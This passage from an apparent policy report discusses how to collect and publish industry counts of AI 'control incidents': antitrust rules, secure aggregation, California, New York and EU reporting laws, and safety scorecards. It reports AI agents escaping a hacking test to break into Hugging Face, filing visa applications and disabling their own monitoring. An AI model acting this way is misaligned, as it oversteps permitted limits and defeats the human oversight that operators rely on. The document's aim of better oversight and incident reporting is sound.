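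DeepSeek is a harder case because, according to Meserole's testimony, it has been accused of adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs without permission. The Forum's members are unlikely to share warnings with a company they suspect of this. But a company can submit a yearly count without seeing anyone's warnings, so the survey could include many more companies than the Forum does. The Forum has said it wants to pilot its exchange with other frontier developers.

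Membership doesn't guarantee participation. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

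The four companies that disclosed break-ins by their own agents in 2026 are all members of the Forum, so a Forum survey would have included every developer known to have had one. But developers outside the Forum may have had break-ins they didn't find or didn't disclose. In API's early data, the refineries missing from the survey seem to have had higher event rates.

### What antitrust law allows

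US antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from exchanging information unless they do so as part of an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. Because an exchange can help companies make such an agreement or check that everyone is keeping to it, courts look at the details of the exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that had pooled salary data with a consultant's help, the appeals court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether the public could see them. It treated public release as a point in favour of an exchange, so a survey that published its results would be safer in this respect than one that showed them only to members.

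Companies used to have a simpler test. In a 1996 policy on health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. Except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a trade association, managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each published statistic.
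- No company accounted for more than 25% of a statistic by weight.
- Nobody could identify an individual company's figures from the results.

Lawyers in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the commission followed in July. A department official argued that algorithms had made old and pooled data more valuable to competitors. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

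The withdrawals didn't make such surveys illegal, but companies lost the assurance that the agencies would not challenge them. In June 2026, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what developers may share under antitrust law. A collector can at least describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

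An annual count of control incidents has little to do with prices or wages, so the count on its own carries little risk. The exposure data are more sensitive, because the number of tasks that a developer's agents carried out last year indicates how much it sold, whereas a refinery's hours worked reveal little about its business. The collector should therefore not share any developer's exposure figure with the other developers.

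Developers disagree about whether they need government permission to cooperate on safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for one and cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety.

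Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. A person familiar with the matter said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. A count of control incidents would probably fall under loss of control. The exemption would be more useful for the exposure data, but it is less clear that it would cover them.

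The day before Lehane spoke, Trump had called fears about AI's existential risks "a hoax". A few days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to rivals doing so together. Their evidence includes public statements by chief executives and senior employees.

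This is only a complaint, and a safety survey is very different from an agreement to slow down. But the survey could become part of such an agreement. If developers promised each other to pause training whenever the industry's incident rate passed a certain level, they would be using the rate to restrict output. The arrangement would be much harder to object to if each developer read the published rate and made its own decision.

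The government's involvement in the Accord wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had coordinated their purchases of surplus petrol. The companies argued that officials had known and approved, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. OpenAI's position on this point seems right for a simple count, and Amodei's seems right for anything that affects how fast companies build.

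### How an average gives away a company's figure

The last condition of the old safety zone, that nobody can identify a company's figures, is the hardest one for AI. Suppose six developers report these invented figures to the Forum:

| Developer | Control incidents | Agent tasks (millions) | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
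| D | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| F | 14 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Industry | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |

The Forum publishes only the bottom row. Then A to E each decide to publish their own figures, perhaps because their customers ask for them. Together they had 36 incidents in 33 million tasks. Anyone can subtract these from the industry total and find that F, which never agreed to publish anything, had 14 incidents in 7 million tasks, the worst rate of the six.

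Members can do this sooner than outsiders because they know their own figures. If only A, B, C and D publish, an outsider learns that E and F had 18 incidents between them. E knows that four were its own, so it learns that F had 14.

The data also fail the 25% test because F accounts for 28% of all the incidents, even though there are six contributors and the old rule required only five. Breakdowns would be worse, because if the Forum published a separate figure for break-ins and only two developers had any, each could work out the other's number.

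Revised totals can also reveal a new member's incident count. Suppose a seventh developer joins and the Forum recalculates last year's total to include it, so that readers can follow the trend. If the total rises from 50 to 57, readers can infer that the newcomer had seven incidents. API also revises its earlier figures, but one refinery among about 90 is much harder to pick out.

The Forum could publish only the rate of 1.25. To find F's rate, a reader would then need to know how many tasks each developer's agents did, though estimates of the developers' market shares might be enough for a good guess. But readers would also lose the number of incidents, which they need to tell whether a change in the rate is due to more than chance.

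### Codes, data managers and encryption

Coded results work for RNNP because the letters stand for many installations. With only six developers, they would reveal more than an industry average does. Each developer that published its own rate would reveal its letter, leaving fewer possible letters for the others. The Forum could assign new letters every year, but then readers couldn't see whether the worst performer was improving. It would be safer to publish only the industry average and tell each member privately whether its rate was above or below that average.

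An independent data manager would keep members from seeing each other's submissions. The secretariat of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) already plays a similar role. The Forum's own staff could do the job, but a university or an accounting firm would be more credible because the members fund the Forum. The manager could also ask members about figures that looked wrong.

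But a manager can't stop anybody from subtracting published figures. Removing names isn't always enough to satisfy antitrust authorities either. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and sold them reports without company names. Chicken buyers, who sued separately, alleged that the processors could still tell which company each figure came from.

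A private manager would also have to hand over the returns if a court ordered it to. The US statistics bureau can refuse because a federal law protects SafeOCS reports. Hiring an accounting firm wouldn't give the Forum that protection, and its members' lawyers are likely to raise this because a lawsuit is already under way.

**Encrypted aggregation** would let the Forum calculate the total without anyone seeing the individual returns. In a simple version, each developer splits its count into three random-looking parts and sends each part to a different organisation. For a count *x*, the parts satisfy

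s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = x (mod M)

where M is a number larger than any possible total, and "mod M" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by M. Suppose M is 100 and F has 14 incidents. F picks 61 and 27 at random, and the third part must then be 26, because 61 + 27 + 26 = 114, which leaves 14. Each organisation adds up the parts it received from the six developers. The three subtotals together give 50, the industry total. No organisation can work out F's count unless all three combine their parts.

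The method is practical for a group this small. In 2020, researchers at MIT described SCRAM, an encrypted platform on which six large companies had pooled data on their cybersecurity measures and on losses from 49 security incidents. None of the companies had to show its data to the others or to the researchers.

Encryption doesn't change the published total, so the subtraction still works. It also hides the individual returns, so nobody can query a strange one. If F entered 4 instead of 14, the total would be 40 and the industry would seem safer than it was. Auditors could catch such errors by checking each return at the developer before encryption, and the Accord's signatories will soon have auditors.

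The collector could make the subtraction less useful by adding a random number to the total before publishing it. If the random error is typically about 5, somebody who knew the other five counts could place F's only between roughly 4 and 24, which isn't enough to tell whether F had the best rate or the worst. The loss of accuracy is modest, because a count of 50 already varies by about 7 by chance, and the added error raises that to about 9. But the errors average out over several years, so a developer with a steady record would become easier to identify. The collector would also have to persuade the public to trust a safety figure that it had deliberately made less accurate.

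The Forum could instead forbid members to publish their own figures. That would protect F, but competitors would be agreeing to withhold safety information from their customers, which is bad for safety and might well be illegal. It would be more honest to tell members at the start that their incident counts may become known, and to promise confidentiality only for the exposure data and the detailed accounts of what went wrong, which the Forum can protect.

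## Government collection through incident laws, federal channels and AI institutes

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, a government can order developers to report. California and the European Union already have incident reporting laws for the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But legislators wrote these laws to learn about serious harm, so the reports may provide very little data for an indicator.

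### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the AI software repository Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

California officials believed this case fell below the state's reporting threshold, though an AI incident reporting system should catch cases like it. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI. GovAI also observes that the public learned of this year's incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

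### What the three laws cover

California's law, known as **SB 53**, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
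- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. The fourth is more debatable because the agents got past limits that OpenAI had set, and a hacking test isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the law also requires deception, and the state would have to find that the breach showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

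The American Petroleum Institute counts a spill of seven barrels of crude oil as a Tier 1 event even if it does no harm. SB 53 has no such threshold. Except in the deception cases, an incident counts only if someone is hurt or a huge amount of property is lost.

New York amended its **RAISE Act** before it took effect, replacing broader triggers with definitions that largely follow California's. The act gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, and applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

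The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these developers, but the EU's code of practice does, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

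| Law | Who gets the report | Deadline | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly, anonymised, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The office is to report yearly |
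| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | No yearly count required |

If the EU's five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face breach and ran from when OpenAI identified its agents, the first report was due on 25 July. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office doesn't prove that the law required one, because the company may have sent it as a precaution. The code mentions cyberattacks by name, but the Act's definition depends on serious harm.

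The next table gives the most likely reading of each law for several kinds of event.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model and somebody dies | Reportable | Reportable |
| An agent breaks into a company but injures nobody | Missed | Probably reportable |
| Thieves steal a model's weights but nobody gets hurt | Missed | Probably reportable |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, without causing harm | Reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably missed |
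| An agent files visa applications on a live government website | Missed | Probably missed |
| A safeguard stops an agent just before it escapes | Missed | Missed, except as background to a serious incident |
| A developer has no incidents all year | No return required | No return required |

The last row matters most for an indicator. None of the three laws requires developers to file a return when they have nothing to report, or to disclose how much their agents did, so the authorities will have no confirmed zeros and no denominator for calculating incident rates.

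California comes closest to publishing an indicator. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the state doesn't count the Hugging Face breach, the first total could easily be zero. By the Poisson formula, a year with no incidents is compatible with a true average of up to three a year. If the total is one or two, removing the company's name will do little to hide its identity, because journalists will probably have identified the company already.

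These laws also don't force developers to find incidents quickly, because the deadlines run from discovery. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga notes that the false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. He also calculates that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Fischer and Presta reported that the company had waited a month. If that month began when OpenAI found the breach, finding it had taken almost eight weeks, and a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 12-week delay by at most about four weeks.

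### What Washington did in October

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws, and the White House has so far relied on pressure. On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, an AI policy task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Hoefer writes that after Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not define an incident or name a penalty.

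The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability".

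Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for designing a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan adds that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. But two days later the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

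Officials don't want to depend entirely on what companies report. Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). For safety indicators, auditors would be most useful if they checked a developer's incident logs against its transcripts, because the developer's own count leaves out any incidents it missed.

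An early warning has to arrive quickly, even if some of it turns out to be wrong, while a yearly count can wait until investigators know what happened. To allow for both, the EU code has developers send a first report, update it at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Michael could use a similar sequence and take the yearly count from the final reports.

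In November the task force became more conciliatory. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also recommended 12 months of regulatory leniency for companies that report cyber incidents in good faith, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes the leniency as relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says it was meant to get AI companies to report incidents.

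Michael also promised on 4 November that within a week or two the task force would publish a list of all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. None of the deadlines CNA reported from the 3 December meeting with the Accord's signatories is for incident reporting.

A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This would give the government more reports, but the bill would not cover developers without big defence contracts.

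### The federal definitions

The most useful federal step for an indicator is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document from the standards institute NIST (through CAISSI), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It came out the day after the task force's first meeting. Its definition of a **control incident** covers "significant uninstructed actions" by one or more AI agents that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" set by the operator to limit the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions.

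The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include making payments, contacting outsiders and controlling physical equipment without authorisation.

An event counts as a **control near-miss** if it "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. For example, an event would normally qualify if an agent found a way out of its test environment and the network firewall stopped it.

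The definition of a control incident covers both the Hugging Face breach and the visa case, which probably falls outside all three laws. The definition is therefore a better starting point for an indicator than any of the legal thresholds.

The definition is not yet precise enough for two developers to produce comparable numbers. "Significant" has no threshold, and an "implicit" policy is one that nobody wrote down. If an agent without permission to email outsiders sends a stranger a harmless question, one developer may log a control incident, while another may decide that the action wasn't significant. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. For the same reason, API doesn't compare companies on Tier 3.

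The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker causes. If somebody hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot. A company whose database an agent deletes probably doesn't care whether somebody tricked the agent.

The distinction is still useful for a safety indicator, because better control of a model and better defence against attackers are different achievements. AI collectors could list attacks separately, as IOGP does with sabotage, and publish both numbers. They would have to allow for corrections, since it may take weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved.

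The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. If developers report only incidents in training and testing, the count will miss incidents at their customers. GovAI sees the opposite weakness in existing reporting laws and wants them to include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. A complete indicator would cover both kinds of incident, preferably as separate figures, because testers may deliberately remove safeguards that customers have.

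In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as a subject for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The update could be a good place to set a severity scale, with worked examples like API's.

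### Where the federal reports go

The document also sets out who should hear about an incident. As National Law Review summarises the steps, a developer should:

1. tell the parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target
2. make any report that the law requires, such as a cybersecurity report to CISA or law enforcement
3. voluntarily send information about the control incident or near-miss to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center
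4. share details with the public when and where appropriate

In voluntary reports, developers should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than describing only the system it compromised. This should make the reports more useful to engineers at other companies. If an agent broke in with a stolen password, for example, those engineers would learn much more about agents from an account of why it went looking for a password than from the fact that it used one.

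These channels are meant for reports of individual events. The agencies could count the reports, but the total would depend on how many developers chose to send them. The NSA and CAISSI, which receive the voluntary reports, would also need to compare their records, or the NSA might know of incidents that CAISSI did not.

Michael's planned system may count yet another set of events, because it is supposed to include jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attack by a person, so on its own it isn't a control incident. If the White House announced 500 incidents and CAISSI announced 60, both could be right, so Congress and the public would need to know which definition each used.

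### Could the AI institutes keep the numbers?

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute know much more about AI agents than a state emergency office does. Both already work with developers, and neither regulates them. But they lack the legal powers that make government collection attractive.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand data | None, relies on voluntary agreements | None, relies on voluntary access |
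| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year |
| Leadership | No permanent head | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Recent publication | Has stopped publishing its research | Published its July test incident |
| Confidentiality | General exemptions for business secrets | General exemptions for business secrets |

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Money probably isn't the main obstacle to a yearly survey. With fewer than a dozen returns, a few people could run it part-time. Investigating the incidents and checking each company's classifications would require more specialists.

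CAISI's instability is a bigger problem. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now also the center's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. An indicator is most useful when it is published for years without interruption, so a body that may stop publishing is a poor choice to publish one.

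Its independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the government might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be true, but developers and voters would have good reason to wonder whether the center would report a sharp rise in incidents before an election.

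American developers also have to consider that enforcement officials, including prosecutors, might read a candid report that CAISSI passes to the White House. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is one of the task force's four leaders. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement, and this group is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

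SafeOCS addressed this by separating the collector from the regulator. CAISSI can't offer the same protection, because NIST isn't a statistical agency that can promise confidentiality under CIPSEA. US freedom of information law exempts confidential business information, but a court could still order CAISSI to hand over a report. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects some exchanges of information about digital threats, but it probably doesn't cover a count of an agent's uninstructed actions, and according to CNA it was due to expire in December 2026.

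The UK institute has more money and a better recent record of publication. But it belongs to the ministry that makes AI policy, and it depends on American companies for access to many of the models it tests. British freedom of information law also exempts commercial secrets and information given in confidence, though these exemptions don't bind a court either. A developer in California may hesitate to give a foreign government its incident records, especially if it hasn't given them to the US government.

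**Testing a company's models makes it harder for an institute to also hold that company's confidential data.** Suppose a developer tells an institute in confidence that its agents have twice disabled their own monitoring. The institute's testers would want to look for this behaviour in the next model, but the company will then feel punished for its honesty with a harder test. If the testers don't look for it, they may fail to warn the public about a danger the institute already knows of.

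Developers can also put pressure on an institute. An institute without legal powers needs developers to keep giving it early access, and a developer that looked bad in its annual survey could withdraw its next model from testing. Havtil doesn't have this problem in Norway, because it can use a company's poor figures to plan inspections that the company can't refuse. The AI institutes lack both Havtil's powers and the statistics bureau's confidentiality.

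An institute would also have to count its own incidents. In the UK institute's July test runs, agents took unauthorised action in the real world while the institute, not the developers, controlled them. Counting such incidents against a model's developer may make that developer reluctant to allow difficult tests, but leaving them out would hide some of the most revealing incidents of the year. The incidents should probably go on a separate line under the institute's name.

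It would be better to divide the work. In the United States, CAISSI could write the definitions and train the people who classify incidents, while the Census Bureau collected the companies' reports. Both belong to the Commerce Department, and the bureau can promise statistical confidentiality. CAISSI specialists who helped with difficult cases would have to sign confidentiality agreements, as SafeOCS's outside experts do, and take no part in testing those companies' models.

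The Office for National Statistics could play the same role in Britain. Its staff commit a crime if they disclose information that identifies a company, although the law makes exceptions for court orders and criminal investigations. Neither statistics office has experience with AI incidents, and a voluntary survey would still depend on developers agreeing to join.

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these government bodies with broad legal power over developers' data. It can demand documents from developers of the most capable models and fine them, so it could probably collect more complete data than either institute. But because it is also the regulator, companies may give it only what the law requires.

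### Singapore's pilot

National collectors will have trouble with incidents that cross borders. In the Medicare breach, the developer was in California and the victim in Australia. California's law would not have required a report.

The international pilot that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October could help with this. His plan to start by agreeing on incident categories makes sense. If each country builds its own system first, the definitions will be harder to change later, and any change will make new figures impossible to compare with old ones.

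Wong's model is aviation. Under long-standing rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an aircraft accident happens is responsible for investigating it and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. AI has no such rule, so the Hugging Face breach could appear in the records of the EU, Washington and a future pilot. Anyone adding up the three totals would then count it three times. The pilot could prevent this by giving each incident a number and making one country responsible for its record.

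If most participants are countries without frontier developers, they will hear about incidents from victims. The Mitiga executive estimates that only about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, which would mean the other half had no victims to report them.

A pilot could test the categories even without real incident data. The organisers could ask every participant to classify the same 30 descriptions of past incidents. If half call an event a near miss and the others call it an incident, the definition isn't ready. API's trial year in 2010 served a similar purpose.

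### Should near misses be compulsory?

GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory because otherwise an incident could reveal an important safety failure and no one would have to report it or share the lessons. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, because the independent investigators it calls for can't learn much from a near miss if the developer has already deleted the transcript.

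The Frontier Model Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety but prefers voluntary channels for them. Besides its complaint about vague definitions, it makes these arguments:

- If the trigger is too broad, authorities will receive so many reports that they overlook the important ones.

- If sharing a warning with other companies can set off a legal duty to report, companies will share less.
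- If deadlines are too short for a proper analysis, the reports will be unreliable.

The Forum published these arguments in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, and GovAI published its brief in September. The breach weakens the case for leaving near misses entirely to voluntary channels. If an agent can break into a major company without triggering California's law, the state will not hear about one that nearly does. Four of the Forum's members also turned out to have had break-ins, which the public did not learn about through the Forum.

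The Forum is right about the volume of reports, though. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. If even a fraction of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating in September were near misses, no government office could read a full report on each.

But this objection applies to thousands of written reports, not to a yearly count. A large count is as easy to read as a small one, and the same percentage change in it is less likely to be chance. Suppose developers had 40 control incidents and 20,000 near misses last year, and both fell by a fifth this year. The fall from 40 incidents to 32 could easily be chance, but the fall from 20,000 near misses to 16,000 could not be if the near misses were independent events.

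Reported incidents often won't be independent. One badly configured test could let hundreds of agents try the same forbidden action, and a developer that fixed this one mistake would seem to have become much safer. The collector would have to count such a group of attempts as one event, or publish both the number of groups and the number of attempts.

The complaint about vagueness also applies to the federal definition of a near-miss, because what one engineer finds "reasonably foreseeable" another may not. Norway avoids most of this with its list of precursor events and fixed thresholds. An AI collector could start with a few events that need little judgement:

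- An agent reaches the open internet from an environment that should have no connection to it.
- An agent uses a password or access key that nobody gave it.
- An agent switches off or alters the system that monitors it.

Some of these events would already be control incidents under the federal definition. This overlap doesn't affect the count, because each event qualifies whether or not anyone thinks a disaster was close. The Forum wants definitions specific enough for companies to apply consistently, so it might accept such a list even if it rejected a general duty to report near misses.

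The offshore evidence on whether reporting should be compulsory is mixed. BSEE's compulsory form reached far more operators than the voluntary near-miss programme, but compulsory reports of valve failures were still incomplete. There are so few frontier AI developers that a voluntary programme could in theory include all of them, but it would have a big gap if one large developer stayed out. This is a realistic concern because Meta has been reluctant to join common standards.

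Governments could require developers to report yearly counts of a few listed precursor events, even when the count is zero, and leave detailed accounts of most near misses to voluntary channels. They could also state in the law that sharing a warning with another developer doesn't by itself create a duty to report. These measures would meet most of the Forum's objections and still give governments regular figures from every developer, which they now lack. GovAI would probably consider them too weak, because a count doesn't explain why an agent misbehaved. Requiring full reports on the few most serious near misses, perhaps those in which only one safeguard was left, would partly address that concern.

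## Public scorecards that rank AI developers from outside

Several groups already rank AI developers on safety by name, without asking permission. They can do this because they work mostly from what the companies publish. One group has scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, another publishes the AI Safety Index, and a third publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### Scoring safety frameworks on 65 criteria

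At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that describe which dangers a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria.

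The criteria come from a risk management framework that one of the authors, Siméon Campos, had published with others. The framework adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the decisions. One criterion asks whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

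Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A commitment worded "we may consider" earns less than one worded "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed it. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they will accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

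The authors acknowledge that they took the frameworks at face value, so a careful company with a vague document may score too low, and a careless one with a detailed document may score too high. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results. The authors also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Scoring also requires judgement, because the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't sharp.

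The ranking also depends on the weights given to the four groups, which currently count equally. Anthropic leads only because it scored much higher than OpenAI on governance (49% against 35%). OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, and would lead by 33.0% to 32.6% if risk identification counted double, based on the published group scores.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, so the framework was likely to do well by SaferAI's standards even if the raters didn't favour it.

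### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then gave the companies grades from A to F in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score.

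| Company | Index score (maximum 4.3) | Index grade | Framework score (SaferAI) | Disclosed a break-in by its own agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No framework | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No framework | None known |
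| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | None known |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No framework | None known |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No framework | None known |

The Index gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text. The C seems right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Such a small gap means little when the score is an average of the opinions of a few experts, who each decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the result or see how far the experts disagreed.

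Much of the Index measures disclosure and policy. The Information Sharing domain has ten indicators, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Neither of these measures whether the company's safeguards work.

The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. It includes publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. Meta got a D- here, partly for its record on children's safety, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. Yet Meta ranks above both overall, mainly because it did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

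Four of the nine indicators for Current Harms are results on published sets of test problems. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who develop safety tests of this kind. Those in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but not on published tests. The sample is small, but if the industry interviewees are typical, the Index grades companies partly on tests that the companies don't use for their own safety decisions.

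### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

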